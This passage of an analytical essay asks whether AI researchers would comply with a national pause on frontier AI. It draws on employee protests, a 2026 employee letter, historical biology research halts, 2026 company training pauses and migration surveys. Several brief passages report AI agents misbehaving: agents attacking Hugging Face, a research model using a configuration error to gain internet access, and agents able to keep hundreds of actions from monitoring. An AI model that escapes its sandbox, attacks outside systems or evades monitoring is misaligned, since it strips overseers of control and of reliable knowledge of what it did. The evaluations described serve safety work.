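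Microsoft also fired several employees in 2025 after they interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event and occupied its president's office to protest its work for the Israeli military. That September it withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit, after newspapers reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protesters may have contributed to the decision, but the press investigation gave Microsoft a separate reason to act. The company kept its other Israeli contracts.

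Sofia Liguori spent three years at Google DeepMind in London working on software to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration against military uses of the company's AI. When Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal sick-out. She resigned in October after concluding that petitions were not enough, and told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that "we should have gone on strike this year."

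Liguori also described colleagues who accepted military work because they thought the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. Some of them would presumably object to a national pause for the same reason. A researcher who thinks it dangerous to let China have better military AI is likely to think the same about general-purpose AI.

### Why some protests worked

The share of staff who took part partly explains these results. About nine in ten OpenAI employees signed in 2023, and about one in twenty Google employees did in 2018. Google had more than doubled in size by 2026, so the 600 employees who opposed the Pentagon deal that year were fewer than one in 200. But a small share of the staff can be enough if the company can't replace them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from autumn 2026, argues that if a dozen top AI researchers threatened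 to leave, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required.

Legal protection for such protests is limited. American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that this can cover political advocacy connected with their interests as employees. Workers who strike over something unrelated to their jobs may lose that protection. Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers could frame AI safety as a workplace issue, because AI that designs its own successors would also take over their jobs. But its main answer to the risk of being fired is that good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are too scarce to dismiss by the dozen. The post also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over a leak. It argues that the accusation was probably false,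 and if so, scarcity did not protect those three.

The outcome of a protest also depends on what the employer would have to give up. Maven was a small contract in 2018, and Google could drop it and still hope to sell other cloud services. Nimbus was worth more than a hundred times as much, and a press investigation found that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products. By the time Google's staff objected to the classified Pentagon deal, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, so if Google had refused, it would have lost the business without depriving the military of AI.

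Protesters also need another job to go to. OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft, while the people Google dismissed in 2024 had to look for work after a public quarrel with the company. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these conditions matters by itself, particularly since OpenAI's employees met nearly all of them.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, AI workers tried to use this kind of leverage to slow AI down. They urged their executives to pause development until safeguards caught up, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen employees. Some had formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, urged staff who did not resign to consider what leverage they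 had inside their companies.

Many of the executives already agreed with the employees about the danger. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. But both companies were preparing to go public within a year, feared that an agreement between them would break competition law, and worried about losing ground to China. Employees can change a reluctant manager's mind, as they did over Maven, but they have less influence over one who already wants to slow down and won't do it alone.

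### Pacing the Frontier

The largest public statement on the pace of AI by employees of the frontier companies appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

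The signatories of the 2026 letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their statement sets no date or danger level at which a slowdown should begin. Many readers missed this. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development, and an opinion article in Deseret News (2026) summarised their request as slowing down until humans can be sure of controlling the models. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signatories, said, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

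*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, saved on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared similar counts from that evening with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his results.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories | Share of the company's staff |
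|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| All others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

These shares are rough. Trask divided all of Google's signatories by the staff of Google DeepMind alone, but some signatories work elsewhere in Google, so the true share for DeepMind is probably lower. The staff totals also include people in sales, law and recruitment, who had less reason to sign. The signatories include a recruiter, a content producer and several salespeople as well as the leaders of training teams, so only some of them do the research that a pause would stop.

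By 12 August the letter had 1,376 signatories. Even if all of them were engineers or researchers, they would be at most 28 percent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff that the draft treaty's notes attribute to the leading AI companies, and those companies have grown since. Almost no one from xAI or the Chinese labs signed. That matters for any pause that covers only some countries, because few of the people who could legally continue their work, and who might hire those who left, have signed.

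Signing was also fairly safe, at least at the two companies with the most signatories. Anthropic announced its support and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer, unlike the Google staff who opposed theirs by signing the Maven petition.

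Neither Google nor Meta had endorsed the statement when Gold's report appeared. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not yet replied. This may have discouraged some of their employees from signing, although Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared for their careers or wanted to avoid abuse online, but either way they expected signing publicly to harm them somehow, even though the request was mild.

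The signatories also disagreed about whether AI should slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development.

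According to Mowshowitz, the organisers achieved this breadth by asking only for preparation and by speaking of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown. But a signature is therefore weak evidence of how somebody would respond to an actual pause. Gao might welcome one, while Sawyer might think it a mistake and look for work in a country without one, and neither would be going back on anything they had signed.

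Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signatories, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. He was still looking for those improvements, and so were his competitors, but someone in his position would probably be relieved if a law required everyone to stop.

Few of the signatories are known to have made a greater personal sacrifice since. Coxon signed in July and resigned in September. Liguori also signed, although she left over military work and thought attention to rogue AI distracted people from decisions executives were making now. Amodei could sign and keep running a company that trains frontier models, because the statement does not oblige anyone to stop work, refuse a project or turn down a job abroad.

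### A pledge to stop work

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, published two months before *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed a conditional pledge that would have asked for much more. In outline, the draft pledge commits each signatory to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign. The proposal left both numbers open and provisionally listed seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

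Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. A researcher who stops alone loses income and changes almost nothing, because a colleague takes over her work. Under the pledge, she would stop only if many others did, and her company would find it harder to dismiss several hundred people than one. A website would check signatories' employment but keep their names secret until enough people had signed to reach the threshold. Until then, it would publish only the number of signatories at each lab, without naming the lab, so that they could see when the threshold was close and prepare.

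The threshold is demanding because every lab must meet it separately. Nobody has to stop until at least N employees at each lab have pledged, so a shortfall at one lab is enough to keep the pledge from taking effect anywhere.

Suppose that all 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list of July signatories had made the pledge instead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would each have passed a threshold of 50, but xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have had to reach it too, and only 18 signatories worked anywhere other than the first four companies. Even if those 18 had been spread evenly across the three remaining labs, each lab would have had only six. With a threshold of seven or more, the 533 people at Anthropic who were willing to stop would therefore have carried on working.

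The organisers could leave out the Chinese labs or xAI, but that would make the pledge less attractive to anyone who fears falling behind. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders. He concluded that a year-long pause would not work without xAI's staff. He also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers, though perhaps not for much longer.

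The practical barriers are at least as serious. Participants could be fired, and some could not afford several months without pay. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India, and those on H-1B visas would face the 60-day limit if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China might face consequences from their government as well as their employer. The organisers would also need to verify each signatory's employment without alerting the lab, and the author knew of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address.

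There is no public sign that anyone has run the pledge or the survey meant to precede it. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. In autumn 2026, Astral Codex Ten was still discussing strikes over AI safety as something for employees to organise.

That is weak evidence of unwillingness, since nobody seems to have asked them. The author thought the pledge would be useful even if few people signed, because it would show that governments could not leave the matter to the industry. But a researcher might refuse to sign because he expected his competitors to continue, and then stop without complaint when a law applied to all of them.

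### Refusing an employer and obeying a state

A legal pause would shift the risk from people who refuse to work to people who continue. An engineer who resigned over Maven gave up a Google salary, while an engineer who obeyed a pause would avoid prosecution, and her employer might well pay her to do something else. Anyone willing to give up legal, well-paid work for the sake of safety would very probably also give it up when it became illegal. The dozen resignations of 2018 are therefore closer to a minimum for compliance with a pause than to an estimate of it.

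The motives also differ, since most Maven protesters objected to one use of AI and were happy to keep developing it for others. Their success shows that researchers will sometimes refuse work they think is wrong, but obeying a pause would require many of them to give up work they think is right. Researchers who act on conscience could defy the law as easily as follow it. One who believed that his next model would speed up the search for a cancer treatment might see moving abroad as the principled choice.

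Researchers' loyalties may matter as much as their opinions. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were prepared to follow Altman out of the company. By September 2026 he, Amodei and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI had all said they supported slowing down. If they still supported it when a pause became law, their employees would have no familiar leader to follow abroad. A pause they opposed would be riskier, because one of them might move abroad and take a whole team with him.

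He would then need a host that could employ everyone at once and give them enough computing power to continue, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. Microsoft already had the data centres and could have hired most of the staff without arranging new visas. A foreign government would have to supply the chips and grant residency to hundreds of people and their families.

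## Whether scientists kept to past research halts, and the AI company pauses of 2026

Biologists have halted certain kinds of research several times since the 1970s, sometimes by agreement and sometimes because a government cut off funding. As far as anyone knows, most complied. But the halts were mostly short or narrow, and the scientists seldom had much money at stake. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI work, usually for a few weeks at a time, and nobody is publicly known to have left either company because of it.

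### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would copy DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, inside bacteria. Berg had already postponed such an experiment of his own. The signers also included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and were among the people best placed to do the work.

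The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

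Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed it, and no breach is publicly known, although anyone who broke it would have had good reason to keep quiet. Scientists also had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they could not publish the result without admitting the breach. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for the halted experiments. Cohen supplied other groups with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, and asked them to promise not to use it for hazardous combinations.

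Researchers also had plenty of other work. The letter asked only for caution in copying ordinary animal DNA, and later that year David Hogness, who signed it, published work on fruit-fly DNA copied in bacteria.

The known violations came afterwards, when the rewards were larger. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the episode became public only months later. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles went abroad, though he did not emigrate, to carry out an experiment he could not yet do at home. He tried an early gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval.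 NIH withdrew some of his funding.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to halt experiments like those in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, where teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or be used as a weapon. The voluntary halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said that scientists should resume only where governments had settled the rules. The United States had not, so American laboratories and those abroad with American funding were supposed to wait while others could resume.

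The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding, public or private, to stop such work voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a procedure for reviewing individual proposals replaced it.

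The funding pause affected 21 NIH projects at first, and NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them. NIH could follow its researchers' work because they had to describe their experiments in grant applications and progress reports. It had much less information about privately funded work. But high-containment laboratories are expensive, and many virologists could not have continued for long without public money.

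The best-known dispute about compliance concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses. They accepted that it did not, provided that EcoHealth reported any hybrid that grew much better than the original virus. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. In 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. Critics say the experiments broke the pause, but NIH has maintained that the pause did not cover them.

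A pause on AI research would invite similar arguments. Whether an experiment on a new training method counts as capabilities research can depend on what the researcher expects to find, just as the 2014 rule depended on what a virologist could reasonably expect a virus to do. A government would have to settle many such cases before it could count how many researchers had complied.

### Heritable genome editing

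Editing an embryo's DNA and then implanting the embryo would change the genes of the child and any descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to do this until safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed. They set no end date and did not object to scientists editing embryos for basic research, as long as nobody implanted them.

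He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the norm within three years. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no serious penalties. Chinese investigators found he had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

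Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none told the public. The news came out in November 2018, when a journalist found records of the trial. A norm that relies on colleagues to report violations can fail even when they disapprove, because they may not know whom to tell or may not want to betray a confidence.

The reaction to the births was overwhelmingly hostile, and in 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists called for a formal worldwide moratorium. That year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

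Commercial interest has since put new pressure on the norm. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a California company working on embryo editing, had considered doing research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to produce a child until it had shown the method was safe.

### Mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread and kill people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

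Some of the scientists who wrote the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received public money for early work towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal after studying the risks. She could still build synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, because the warning did not cover such cells. The scientists also wanted to protect research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

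No one is publicly known to have defied the recommendation, but it has hardly been tested. The authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a result they were close to achieving. A frontier lab in a pause would have to stop work that it already knows how to do and expects to benefit from within months.

Adamala's decision is still relevant to AI because she stopped when the evidence changed her mind, without waiting for a law. Some capabilities researchers might do the same. But in the surveys, many AI researchers already thought a catastrophe was fairly likely and still preferred not to slow down.

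### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The company pauses of 2026 are the only halts so far to affect frontier AI researchers. Most of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts sets of practice tasks, called environments, and receives rewards for success.

| Company and start | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the reinforcement learning environments it used for its production models | About a month |
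| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, after its own incidents became known in July | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments, some of which were still paused on 31 August |
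| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first training stage of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's summer pause. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each remaining workload before letting it resume. The changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August.

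Fortune (2026) reported that work on smaller models and products continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety, but the company has not said how many people changed roles. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure systems first, so researchers working on capabilities may have had to wait longer to run experiments than those working on safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while the company still held back some smaller experimental runs.

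Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff that year began before the July incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in early April because its models had become more attractive to attackers and its own use of AI agents had grown. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. If Trask's estimate of Anthropic's workforce in July is about right, those engineers were roughly 3 percent of all staff.

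Most of the 150 would not have been doing the work a national pause would stop, since product engineers build the software around a model rather than train it. But some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from reinforcement learning and pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

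Anthropic also froze its reinforcement learning environments for about a month from April. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them, and could then go back to building more. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. After the July incidents, it paused the riskier ones again for several weeks, and by 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning.

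OpenAI paused for a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems arise, according to a Norwegian news report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

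Anthropic's November delay affects more of the people whose compliance would matter. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Another 100 or more were to follow, including senior technical leaders. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

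In early December this delay was still in force, and Amodei had said he would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. The company had not announced any resignations over it.

### How outsiders know that the companies paused

Most of the evidence that the companies paused comes from the companies themselves. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both statements can be true, since the riskier reinforcement learning was only part of Anthropic's training, but outsiders had little way to know in mid-August how much work either company had stopped.

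Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Outside checks have begun but are limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a way for agents inside OpenAI to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

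Some readers also doubted Anthropic's November announcement. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the user Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to move on to the later stages, in which case the pause would set it back very little. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose him if it were false.

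That is plausible, given how many of Anthropic's staff worry about AI, but He Jiankui's colleagues kept his plans to themselves. Transferring more than a hundred people is better evidence that the delay is real, because it is expensive and many employees would notice if the transfer did not happen.

### Who left, and why

The best-known departure of the period was that of Jacob Coxon, who thought the companies were doing too little to slow down. He had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Fears*. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he left Anthropic two months before he would have become entitled to keep his shares in the company.

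Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several important employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, the researcher who had resigned. According to The Irish Times, one wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying".

No news report up to early December attributes a departure to the pauses. This is weak evidence that nobody left because of them. Coxon's warning made headlines, but an engineer who left because security work bored her would probably have said nothing publicly. She might also have moved to another American lab for more money and given that as her reason.

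Even if a pause had made more people leave, the increase would have been almost impossible to see from outside the company. Suppose that 500 people at a company work on reinforcement learning and 10 percent of them leave in an ordinary year. About 1.5 would be expected to leave in any 11-day period. If a pause doubled that rate, about three would leave.

They also had no reason to leave, even if they disliked the pause. They kept their salaries and colleagues, and most expected to be back at their usual work within weeks. Many also owned shares or were waiting for them to vest. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the announcement did not initially reduce the value of its employees' shares.

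A long national pause would remove most of these reasons to stay. If investors expected Anthropic to sell no new models for five years, its shares would probably lose much of their value, and the company might have to lay off staff it no longer needed. An engineer with devalued shares and no job would be far more tempted by a foreign offer than an engineer who spent six weeks of 2026 repairing security flaws on full pay.

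The company pauses show that a lab can move capabilities researchers to other work quickly and without an obvious revolt. That is useful for a government planning the first months of a pause, especially if it could persuade companies to keep paying their staff. Anthropic may be an unusually easy case, because so many of its employees care about safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose the delay himself. He might not support a complete halt, since he wrote in the same announcement that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and his staff might adopt his view.

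### Conditions that a national pause would not share

The scientific halts had several advantages that a national AI pause would lack. The recombinant DNA halt affected few laboratories, and many of their leaders knew each other. The 39 scientists who signed the flu pause included the heads of both teams whose work had caused the alarm. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, many of whom have never met the people who would ask them to stop.

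A larger group is more likely to contain at least one person who breaks the rules. If each of *n* laboratories independently has a probability *p* of breaking a halt, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5 percent, the chance of a breach is 18 percent with 40 laboratories and more than 99 percent with 1,000. Many clinics can edit and implant embryos, so it is not very surprising that a norm against doing so was broken once.

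A single breach would matter less to a pause on frontier AI than to a ban on gene-edited babies. Such a ban fails the first time someone breaks it, because the births cannot be undone, and He Jiankui needed only a small team to produce edited children. A lone engineer cannot train a frontier model, so a pause on large training runs could survive some individual defections.

Funding gave NIH another advantage, because it could stop most of the gain-of-function work it disliked by withholding money, without monitoring every laboratory. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share sale in November 2026. A government would have to use the law or control over chips to stop their work, and neither would reach a company in a country without a pause. American funders had the same difficulty in 2013, when flu researchers who did not depend on them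 could resume first.

The scientists also had less to lose financially. When Berg's letter appeared, no company sold products made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, did not exist until 1976. The race to make insulin soon followed, and the violation in San Francisco happened during it. One case can't prove that money caused the violation, since academic rivalry was also intense. But the AI companies already face both pressures. A pause would have been easier to comply with before they became so valuable.

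Most of the scientists also expected to resume their work. Berg's letter called for a conference to decide what should happen next, and the flu researchers first promised to stop for only 60 days. People who expect to return have a reason to keep their jobs, stay on good terms with their funders and help write the new rules. The gain-of-function pause held for three years without an announced end date, so a fixed date may not be essential. During that pause, however, NIH was making exceptions and its advisers were working on a procedure for restarting the research.

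A pause on frontier AI could also give researchers the prospect of returning to their work if it set out which safety tests a developer must pass before resuming. But the halt that Scher and colleagues contemplate might last for decades, and few researchers could expect to return to their old work before they retired. The restrictions on heritable editing and mirror life are closer to such a halt because they have no planned end, but most scientists have given up little under them, since research on embryos and mirror molecules can continue.

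## What AI researchers say about moving abroad and how many move

Researchers with no prospect of returning to their old work might look for it abroad. Surveys have long found AI researchers open to moving, but the few counts available show that far fewer actually move. There has been a similar gap among American scientists since 2025. After the Trump administration cut research funding, three quarters of respondents to a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving the country. Most of the foreign recruitment programmes that have published figures since then report dozens of arrivals or fewer.

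### Where AI researchers said they might go

The 2019 survey that asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about military work also asked them about migration. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, report answers from 524 people, 17 percent of the 3,030 they contacted. (Their companion paper on ethics counts fewer invitations and gives a response rate of 20 percent.)

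Respondents chose the countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to for work or study" within three years. They could choose as many as they liked, write in others or answer "none of these". The list excluded the country where they already lived.

| Country | Non-residents who gave it more than a 25% chance | Respondents already living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 209 |
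| United Kingdom | 35% | 54 |
| Canada | 28% | 22 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 22 |
| France | 16% | 25 |
| China | 10% | 21 |
| Singapore | 8% | 3 |
| Japan | 6% | 7 |
| Australia | 6% | 5 |
| South Korea | 3% | 11 |
| Israel | 2% | 4 |

Of the respondents who lived in the United States, 37 percent answered "none of these", compared with 23 percent in Germany and between 14 and 17 percent in Britain, Canada, Switzerland and China. The other 63 percent of US respondents therefore thought they had a reasonable chance of moving somewhere. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the study, described even the American figure as evidence of "a highly mobile workforce". That may be too strong, because a researcher with a 30 percent chance of moving to Canada would count as mobile even though she would probably stay where she was.

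The survey also reached the people who move most easily. The average respondent had finished a first degree in 2009, and 360 worked only in academia, compared with 109 only in industry. Young academics often change countries when a doctorate or a short contract ends. An engineer with a permanent job at a frontier lab has no such deadline, so she might well have answered "none of these".

Most foreign AI researchers wanted to move to the United States, but if it paused alone, its own researchers would have to leave to continue the paused work. The next most popular destinations were Britain, Canada and Switzerland. China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, but only around 5 percent of respondents without a first degree from China would consider moving there, compared with about half of those with one.

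Strong research may not be enough to attract researchers to a country. *Skilled and Mobile* cites a 2012 survey of 2,314 *Nature* readers, mostly American and European academics. More than 60 percent expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there. AI researchers might answer differently today, since Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier, which they did not do in 2019.

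### What matters to them in a move

When Zwetsloot and colleagues asked what mattered in a decision to move, 91 percent of respondents chose good professional opportunities. Lifestyle and culture came next (79 percent), then the destination's political climate (66 percent), friends and family there (60 percent) and easy immigration or incentives to move (47 percent). Only 24 percent chose immigration difficulties in the country where they lived, but that option hardly applies to citizens. The share was 40 percent among US residents with a foreign first degree, most of whom were probably not American citizens.

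The 91 percent figure suggests that a pause could make many researchers consider leaving. The survey's example of a professional opportunity was a job offer from an attractive organisation. A national pause would close the most attractive jobs for people who train frontier models, while similar jobs would remain open in countries without a pause. A researcher who had never wanted to leave San Francisco might start to consider moving to London or Beijing.

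But almost everyone cares about having a good job, so we can't tell from the figure who would leave. Respondents could choose every factor that mattered to them and did not have to rank them. A researcher might value professional opportunities and find them at home in permitted work, such as drug discovery. She might also decide that a foreign lab with few chips offered her no opportunities. And if most of her friends and relatives live in California, the factor that 60 percent chose would be a reason to stay.

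None of the migration questions mentioned a pause or any other legal limit on research. Respondents also picked serious problems for AI research in their own country from a list that covered funding, visas, start-ups, a shortage of top researchers and the political climate. Sixty-nine percent of respondents living in the United States said visa problems were serious, yet the country was by far the most popular destination. Researchers apparently put up with a lot of trouble to work near the best labs. If a pause closed those labs' main projects, foreign staff might be less willing to put up with it.

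### Why AI graduates left the United States

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked people who had left the United States why they did so. In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) contacted 2,325 people with AI-related doctorates from leading American universities, most of whom had graduated between 2014 and 2018. They received 254 replies (11 percent) between November 2019 and January 2020, including 43 from people working outside the United States.

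Answering in their own words, about half of the 43 gave family reasons, such as a partner's career or a wish to live nearer to relatives. Thirty-five percent mentioned an attractive research opportunity abroad, 23 percent mentioned immigration problems and 15 percent said their opportunities in the United States were poor or limited. When Aiken and colleagues then gave them a list of factors to rate, 60 percent rated jobs abroad extremely relevant, 57 percent family obligations and 33 percent the American immigration system. In a group of 43, each person accounts for more than two percentage points.

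A pause would have little effect on people who leave for family reasons. It would mainly add to the group who thought their prospects in the United States were poor, which was 15 percent in this survey, or only six or seven people. AI graduates had good job prospects in the United States in 2019, so the small number doesn't show that few would leave if those jobs disappeared.

Family can also keep people where they are. Among graduates who stayed in the United States, location was one of the most common considerations in choosing a first job. Many of them had presumably settled near friends or partners during their doctorates, and a pause would not move those friends and partners abroad.

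Sixty percent of the non-citizen respondents working in the United States reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, and more than three quarters of that group said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. They were all still in the country when they answered, but they may have been sincere, since a problem can make someone more likely to leave without making it probable that they will.

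Aiken and colleagues also asked all respondents to estimate their chance of moving to another country within three years. The average was 24 percent overall and 42 percent among those already working abroad, which implies about 20 percent for those in the United States. China was again unpopular, with 86 percent saying they were not at all likely to move there at any point in their careers. But of the 21 respondents born in China, 71 percent saw at least some likelihood of moving back one day.

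### How many AI researchers left

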